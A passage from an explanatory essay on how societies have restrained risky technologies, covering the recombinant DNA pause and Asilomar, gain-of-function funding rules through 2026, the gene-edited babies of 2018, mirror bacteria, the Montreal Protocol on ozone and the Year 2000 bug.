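### Why it went quickly

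Few laboratories used the technique in 1974 and, as Parson observed, they were closely connected and relied on public funders. The pause requested in the letter was also limited to some experiments and would last only months. Using weakened bacteria then allowed people to restart the work without agreeing on exactly how dangerous it was.

Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. The physicists had a harder problem, because they feared losing a race to Nazi Germany. A biologist who waited until the following spring risked losing a discovery to a rival, which matters a lot to scientists but doesn't threaten their country's survival.

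Timing also helped, because no industry existed in 1974 to defend the technique, and the Asilomar statement noted that it had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, in April 1976, two months before NIH released its guidelines. By the time Congress tried to extend the rules to industry, there were companies to object. A single funder could reach nearly everyone in the field, but only for a few years, which is roughly what Collingridge would have predicted.

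### Complaints about Asilomar

Critics have long said that the agenda was too narrow. The organisers concentrated on accidents and left out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes. Their defenders reply that a four-day meeting could never have settled those questions and might have failed if it had tried. They seem right about the meeting, but that doesn't explain why nobody took up the omitted questions with similar urgency afterwards.

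Others objected that scientists were judging themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it was overseeing research that it funded and promoted. It responded by broadening its advisory committee, which began with 14 members, all scientists. By 1978 the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health.

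The best evidence against the charge that scientists skewed the rules in their own favour comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents reviewed them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and according to Talbot no member knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. If those guidelines had badly favoured the scientists, the residents would probably have demanded something quite different.

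The third complaint is that the danger was much smaller than people feared. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole affair. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Schubert suspects that precautions prevented the harm in other failed alarms, but for ordinary recombinant DNA experiments the hazard was probably small all along. Experts concluded in 1977 that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn the usual laboratory strain into a pathogen. NIH loosened the rules substantially from 1978, and still nobody showed any harm under the weaker precautions.

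The pause was still reasonable. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, outweighs the burden of the precaution, and in 1974 nobody could rule out a large harm. The burden was a delay of about seven months for some experiments, followed by several years of stricter rules than most work needed. The Asilomar statement had said that standards should be strictest at the start, and that many of the hazards might prove less serious than people suspected. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop quickly and then relax the rules as they learn more. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a real danger, because they never had to maintain their restraint in the face of one.

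### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities. Most of it is uncontroversial, but people dispute experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories revealed that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which lasted a year. Unlike the 1974 pause, it came after the experiments that caused the alarm.

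In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later let ten resume. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a process for reviewing individual projects.

COVID-19 made the issue much more prominent, partly because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, which remains disputed. Policy still moved slowly, and the AI researcher Nate Soares has cited this as a bad sign for AI. The government issued a new policy in May 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On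 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work and for a new policy within 120 days. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. The policy, which had to define what work should stop, took 441 days.

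The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Work that might have such results needs review by an independent board. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban mostly doesn't cover designing organisms purely on a computer.

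The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, thinks the critics confuse ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenges them to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that the dangerous kind has helped develop. Laboratories will lose a few contentious projects if reviewers apply the categories narrowly, but the microbiologists' fear is reasonable if reviewers apply them broadly, because much useful work changes which hosts a microbe can infect or which drugs can kill it.

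Scientists saw the need to act after gene splicing was already possible, and restraint has held only where there is federal funding. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research. Under the 2026 policy, a working group will explore the matter. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the old recombinant DNA guidelines after nearly 50 years, and its draft would cover all relevant work at any institution that takes NIH money, whoever pays for the work. A company that takes no NIH money could still ignore the rules, as it could in 1976.

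### The gene-edited babies of 2018

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made editing human embryos practical in the early 2010s. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, publicly discouraged anyone from using it to make gene-edited babies. That December an international summit chaired by Baltimore said that doing so would be irresponsible until there was broad public agreement and better evidence of safety. Leading scientists had recognised the problem after the tool was invented but before anyone used it this way.

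In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

Restraint failed because it depended on everyone's cooperation and was weakly enforced. Chinese guidelines already forbade what He did but carried weak penalties. He raised his own money, so no funder could stop him by withdrawing a grant. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and didn't raise the alarm publicly. The consensus was also less firm than it looked. In 2017 the US National Academies had said that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions, and He cited their report to defend his work.

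A pause is also harder to maintain when more laboratories could break it. If each of ten laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a pause, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent. With 300 laboratories, it falls to about 5 per cent. Recombinant DNA in 1974 was much closer to the ten-laboratory case, and CRISPR in 2018 to the 300-laboratory case.

Most scientists held back, and condemnation of He Jiankui was almost universal. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby, though an American start-up had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

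### A warning against mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause severe infections and spread through the environment. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria.

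This is the only case here in which the warning came well before the capability. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and that several of them had once regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Scientists also lose fairly little by giving up the organism, because chemists can make useful mirror-image drugs without it.

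Official bodies have taken up the warning unusually fast. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that mirror cells could have catastrophic effects, according to the news site KZ24. The firmest commitment came 19 months after the article in *Science*, in a footnote to the American policy of July 2026. The footnote classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars it from federal funding.

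The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that nearly everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a Homeland Security News Wire summary of a RAND strategy, reports that some laboratories have named a living mirror cell as a goal. The strategy also lists people who doubt the danger or think they can control it as a concern, and it calls for the United States to begin by engaging China.

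The 38 scientists argue that the usual method of adjusting rules as evidence comes in would offer little protection against mirror bacteria, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. Asilomar's participants relied on that method, since they could let experiments proceed behind barriers and relax the rules when nothing went wrong. The 38 scientists instead want convincing evidence of safety before anyone builds a mirror bacterium. Restraint has held so far, but nobody yet knows how to make one, and a ban on American federal funding would not stop a private company or a laboratory abroad.

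## The ozone layer: a treaty agreed before the proof was complete

American chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, around 1930 to replace the toxic or flammable gases in early refrigerators. CFCs aren't flammable or toxic and react with few other substances, so manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists calculated that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cut CFC production, although scientists were still unsure whether CFCs had damaged the ozone layer yet.

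### How a stable gas destroys ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms. There is very little ozone overhead: if all of it came down to ground-level pressure, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick. CFCs are too stable to break up in the lower atmosphere, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Two reactions follow:

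- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so the atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Bromine, which comes from fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons, does the same thing more efficiently.

Ozone loss is worse over Antarctica because of a process that nobody predicted in 1974. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, explains that a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and thin clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

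### The spray-can ban and the stall that followed

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published their calculation in *Nature* in June 1974. They had no measurements of ozone loss. The National Academy of Sciences largely supported them in September 1976, and the next month American regulators announced plans to phase out CFCs in most spray cans. The ban followed in March 1978. In the United States, the recognition lag, from the paper to the announcement, was about 28 months, and the decision lag, from the announcement to the ban, was about 17.

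The ban was fairly easy because other propellants, such as butane, were cheaper, and many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and a cap on production capacity that still allowed its factories to produce much more.

In 1977 Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and so endanger health or welfare. Under this standard, the agency didn't have to wait for proof of damage before acting.

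In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration had little interest in pursuing them. The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because few customers would pay more for a new refrigerant while CFCs remained legal. World CFC production, which had fallen after 1974, began to rise again as refrigeration, foam and electronics grew.

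### Two events in 1985

In March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised research and cooperation but no cuts. The United States and its allies had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, and the Europeans had wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side wanted the other to adopt the policy it already had at home. The signatories agreed to keep negotiating, aiming for a binding protocol by 1987. If the convention marks international recognition of the problem, recognition came nearly eleven years after the warning.

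Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors. People soon called the thinning the ozone hole.

Farman's team suspected chlorine. Other scientists thought that changing winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, or that nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle were responsible. An expedition in 1986 found evidence for chlorine but did not settle the cause. In August and September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and took the decisive measurements, which showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the preliminary results at the end of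 September, two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

### What produced the treaty

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators relied on models of the global atmosphere, none of which could explain the Antarctic ozone hole. He rejects the idea that the hole frightened governments into signing. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, scientists from several countries compared their models, leaving Antarctica out, and found that all of them predicted significant ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. Benedick calls the treaty preventive, and he gives much of the credit to American leadership and to Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme.

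Parson, whose survey of technological risks appeared earlier, had already written a history of the case, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He agrees that the hole was not the main cause, but he puts less weight on diplomacy. He argues that individual scientific findings rarely change policy, because opponents can always point to a contrary one. Findings have more influence once a broad, credible group of experts combines them in a single assessment. About 150 scientists from several countries produced one in 1986, under NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other bodies. They reported, among other things, that the amount of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled between 1975 and 1985. After that, a government could still argue about the size of a cut, but it could hardly maintain that unlimited growth was safe.

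The political scientist Karen Litfin disagrees with both of them about the hole. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argues that it influenced the talks, even though negotiators officially ignored it, because it made precaution seem sensible. She is probably right that it affected the mood, since the negotiators read newspapers and an unexplained hole showed that the models could miss something large.

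The timing doesn't settle the argument, because so much changed between the deadlock in Vienna and the agreement in Montreal. Besides the hole and the assessment, there was a lawsuit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act under the Clean Air Act, and a settlement in early 1986 required the agency to decide on new rules by late 1987. American companies now faced possible limits at home that their European competitors would escape, so they had good reason to prefer a treaty.

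In September 1986 the main American industry group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production. DuPont followed, saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Some writers conclude that DuPont supported the treaty to sell expensive new chemicals, and this may explain some of its willingness, but the company resisted deep cuts. It opposed the American proposal of late 1986 for an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Eleven days later a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the likely main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

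Refrigerator makers had no good replacement for CFCs when the treaty was agreed in 1987. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but companies developed them in earnest only once limits were coming. The treaty therefore did not depend on having substitutes ready for sale.

The lawsuit and the assessment seem to have contributed most to the treaty of 1987. The lawsuit explains why American companies changed their position when they did, and the assessment explains why the Europeans found it hard to keep refusing. American officials still faced opposition at home. In May 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, which would have meant adapting to the change instead of steering it. Critics pointed out that this would not protect crops or fish. The ozone hole had much more influence on what happened next, because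 once scientists had traced it to chlorine, governments quickly tightened the treaty.

### Weak targets that governments could tighten

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The industrialised countries promised to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Countries that used very little could delay these steps by ten years.

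Halving was too little, as some simple arithmetic shows. If *C* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* is yearly emissions and τ is the gas's average lifetime, then the amount changes each year by

***E* − *C*/τ**

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, so roughly 1 per cent of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s people were releasing about five times as much as the atmosphere removed. Halving emissions would still have left them at two and a half times the rate of removal, so the amount in the atmosphere would have kept rising. Holding it steady would have required a cut of about 80 per cent.

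The negotiators made up for the weak targets by making them easy to change. Panels of experts would review the science, the effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the change would bind every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still required ratification.

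The targets for industrialised countries changed as follows:

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Halve from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| **Halons** | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| **Carbon tetrachloride** (used to make CFCs) | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| **Methyl chloroform** (a solvent) | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
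| **HCFCs** (weaker substitutes for CFCs) | No limit | No binding limit | End by 2030 |

Parson thinks the technology panels were the cleverest part of the design. Many of their members were engineers from the companies that used the chemicals, so they knew what was practical. In 1989 they reported that industrialised countries could eliminate nearly all their CFC use by 2000. The prospect of tighter limits gave companies a reason to look for alternatives, and each success made the next cut easier to agree on. Northern Telecom, a Canadian electronics company, spent about $1 million to stop using CFC solvents and saved about $4 million, having found that it could make circuit boards that hardly needed cleaning.

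The ozone treaty started with weak rules and tightened them later, whereas Asilomar's participants started with strict rules and relaxed them. Starting weak lets governments act before they agree on how large the danger is, but the CFCs that factories released in the meantime will stay in the air for decades. That delay was tolerable for ozone, which recovers once the chlorine has gone, but starting weak would be a poor way to handle something like mirror bacteria.

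Two other provisions brought in countries that might have stayed out. The first restricted trade. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them or import products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) the economist Scott Barrett argues that such restrictions work by tipping, meaning that once enough countries have joined, the rest do better to join too. Suppose a country saves *c* by staying outside and would lose *b* if it were shut out of the whole world market, and members make up a share *s* of that market. The country does better to join when *s* > *c*/*b*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, it should join once members make up more than 40 per cent of the market. The treaty took effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the members' share was large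 from the start.

The other provision was financial help for developing countries. China and India had refused to join a treaty that would make refrigeration more expensive just as their people were beginning to afford it. In London, the industrialised countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It would have $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

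### A slow recovery

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The atmosphere has responded much more slowly. The level of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, 13 years after the treaty, and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

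In 2022 the scientists who assess the ozone layer for WMO and the UN Environment Programme expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Researchers now expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full report of the next WMO and UN Environment Programme assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

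A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether the layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. But NASA ozone scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres) larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

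Scientists estimate what the treaty prevented by simulating a world without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely. In their model, the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, and summer sunlight at middle latitudes becomes more than twice as effective at burning skin. The chemistry is sound, but it is hard to believe that governments would have let production grow for 80 years as sunburn worsened. Assuming that they would is an example of the sleepwalk bias that Schubert describes. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) studied a shorter period, which leaves less room for unrealistic assumptions, and estimate that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013. Even a late response would have left a lot of extra chlorine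 in the air for decades.

Monitoring has also revealed some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

The treaty's exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, is proving harder to deal with. Negotiators didn't limit them because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that both assumptions were wrong. According to their figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use rose by 163 per cent between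 2000 and 2024, about 3.6 per cent now escapes, and recovery at middle latitudes could be delayed by about seven years, to 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, much later than the assessment's 2040, so the two evidently measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

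The substitutes included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These contain no chlorine, so they spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added limits on HFCs to the same treaty through the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Funding for this work is falling. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.2 to 1.7 billion was needed, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026). The secretariat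 calls the new sum adequate, but it is well below the panel's estimate.

### How favourable the conditions were

A few chemical companies made almost all the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to make the substitutes. Regulators therefore had few producers to watch, and most of those could survive losing the product.

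The costs were also small compared with the expected benefits. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports the American government's estimates from the time of the treaty. Compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Such long-range figures are very rough, but even if no other country cut CFCs, the estimated benefit was nearly $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore had reason to act whatever other countries did, which is seldom true of cuts in greenhouse gases.

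These advantages were less obvious in advance. The American industry group warned that equipment worth $135 billion depended on CFCs, which sounds like lock-in. But the treaty limited new production, so people could keep using their refrigerators until they wore out. And Parson counts CFCs among the harder risks to control, because they did harm in a way that was new to science.

The treaty worked less well for chemicals that were harder to replace. Airlines still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft because they lack an effective alternative. Industrialised countries agreed that by 2005 they would stop most uses of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. But California's strawberry growers had no substitute they liked as much, and they kept winning exemptions until 2016.

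## The Year 2000 bug: a threat with a fixed date

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, mostly in the second half of the 1990s, and very little went wrong when the date came. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

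### How two missing digits cause trouble

Suppose a pension program subtracts a woman's birth year, 1930, from the current year to get her age, using only the last two digits of each. In 1999 it correctly calculates 99 − 30 = 69. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 30 = −30. Some programs would stop at a negative age. Others would drop the minus sign and treat her as 30, which is worse because nobody sees an error message.

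Date comparisons also go wrong, sometimes before 2000. *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a 1985 discussion on the early online forum Usenet, gives the example of a backup tape made on 1 October 1999 that a company wants to keep for four months. The tape's expiry year is stored as 00, which is less than 99, so the computer treats the tape as expired and erases it the next day.

The software engineer Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes how a school invited Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, to join its class for four-year-olds in 1992, when she was 104, because the records gave her birth year only as 88.

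Leaving out the century made sense at first. A punched card had 80 columns, so dropping the "19" from two dates freed 5 per cent of the card. Computer memory cost about a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Programmers also expected their work to be replaced within a few years. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress he had never imagined they would last.

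Programmers kept storing years as two digits after memory became cheap, partly because new programs had to exchange data with old ones. *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) puts more weight on habit, since people wrote two-digit years long before they had computers.

### Bob Bemer's warnings

Bob Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped create the business language COBOL, saw the problem early. In the late 1950s he devised a way to store four-digit years for a group of Mormons who wanted to computerise their genealogical records, according to Taylor, in *The History and the Hype*. In 1960 he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years everywhere. Time reports that the US National Bureau of Standards considered the question in 1967 and kept two-digit years under pressure from the Pentagon. Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, to little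 effect.

By then the two-digit year was becoming hard to change. IBM had used it in its System/360 computers, which dominated the industry, and a company that switched alone would have had trouble sharing data. Four-digit years would also have cost a manager money in 1971, and the benefit would have gone to a successor 29 years later. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would fail in 2000. The manager laughed and said it wouldn't be a problem until de Jager was 45.

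Bemer blamed managers and customers for the bug. He told Dr. Dobb's *Programming Paradigms* in 1998 that even the need to save memory was a poor excuse. If people had written the year first, programs would not have needed extra code to rearrange dates before comparing them.

Unlike ozone depletion, the fault was never in scientific doubt. Anyone could check the subtraction and everyone knew the deadline, but those with the power to act ignored the fault for about 25 years.

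### The response, 1993 to 2000

De Jager's first article on the bug, in March 1993, got little attention. His second, published in *Computerworld* that September as "Doomsday 2000", got much more, although he told IT World Canada that the headline was not his. Even so, a British survey in May 1995 found that only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 70 per cent of computer managers. Only 8 per cent of organisations had done a full audit.

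Large companies mostly came to accept the problem around 1996 or 1997. Counting from Bemer's 1971 article, recognition took about 25 of the 29 years available. Companies could then act quickly because they needed nobody's permission to repair their own systems, and several outsiders pushed them to do so:

- By 1997 most auditors had told clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose essential systems could fail.
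- Visa found that 10 per cent of its card terminals rejected cards expiring after 1999, and it threatened banks with monthly fines until they fixed them.
- Many insurers excluded date failures from their business policies, which left the losses with the companies.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission warned public companies that its anti-fraud rules applied to what they disclosed about the bug, and took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness.

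Companies were reluctant to share what they found. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem attributed this mainly to fear of lawsuits and of losing ground to competitors. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements they made in good faith.

Governments moved later. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Bill Clinton in 1996 to appoint someone to lead the federal effort, but Clinton did not create a council to lead it until February 1998. Its chairman, John Koskinen, set up more than 20 working groups with industry. When the United Nations held its first meeting on the bug that December, about 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and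 by then nearly all of them had a serious national programme.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a system. They could expand every year to four digits, which was permanent but meant changing all the connected programs and files together. Or they could use "windowing", which kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, for example 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper but postponed the problem to the end of the window, and Thomas says nobody knows how many systems still use it.

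In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Collingridge's argument fits the years before people recognized the problem, when faulty code piled up and became expensive to replace. Once people took the problem seriously, they found much cheaper ways to solve it, which fits Schubert's argument.

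Organisations also made plans to run services by hand if repairs failed, and they put extra staff on duty. On New Year's Eve, emergency managers in all 50 American states were at work at the same time for the first time.

### Why people could act so quickly

The fixed date made delay hard to defend. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury pointed out that firms could plan for this shock because, unlike most economic shocks, its timing was known precisely. Laboratory experiments also suggest that groups cooperate better when they know exactly where a dangerous threshold lies. But knowing the date did not lead people to recognize the problem sooner, and it helped only once the date was near enough to fall within the careers of the people in charge.

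Programmers also knew how to fix the bug. Repairing millions of programs was tedious, but it didn't require inventing a substitute, as chemical companies had to do for CFCs. And a bank that ignored the bug would lose its own records and customers, so it had a selfish reason to make the repairs that everyone else needed from it.

Countries also had nothing to gain by leaving the fault in place. A country that repaired its computers was safer whatever its rivals did, whereas one that gave up nuclear weapons might be vulnerable to a country that kept them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN and the World Bank set up to share information, attributed the unusual degree of cooperation to a common threat and to countries' dependence on one another's systems.

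### What it cost and what still failed

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected estimates from government departments, the research firms IDC and Gartner, and a journalist at *Newsweek*.

| Spending by | Estimate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.3 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States as a whole | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
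| United States as a whole | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States as a whole | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | *Newsweek* journalist |

These figures are rough. Many organisations counted their lines of code and budgeted a dollar for each, and some of the money bought new equipment they would soon have needed anyway.

The bug caused hundreds of failures, most of them minor. A rollover fault shut down 800 slot machines in Delaware, and another caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process some satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and the Pentagon received only a trickle of data for several days. The most serious harm that Thomas describes was in Britain, where a laboratory computer serving nine hospitals miscalculated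 the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

### Was the work necessary?

The economist John Quiggin doubted the danger in 1999. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that critical systems needed a vigorous effort but argues that most others could have been left until they failed, a policy called "fix on failure". Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small firms everywhere ignored the problem, but none of them suffered badly.

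Quiggin blames the overspending on lopsided incentives. A manager who spent too much could always say the repairs had worked, but one who spent too little risked being sued if anything failed. That risk was greatest in English-speaking countries, which rely more on lawsuits and also spent heavily.

In Italy, court computers did break down in Naples and Venice, and the governments of 20 small towns reported problems. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a country can't hide a long blackout or a collapse of its banks, so Italy is still good evidence against the most frightening predictions.

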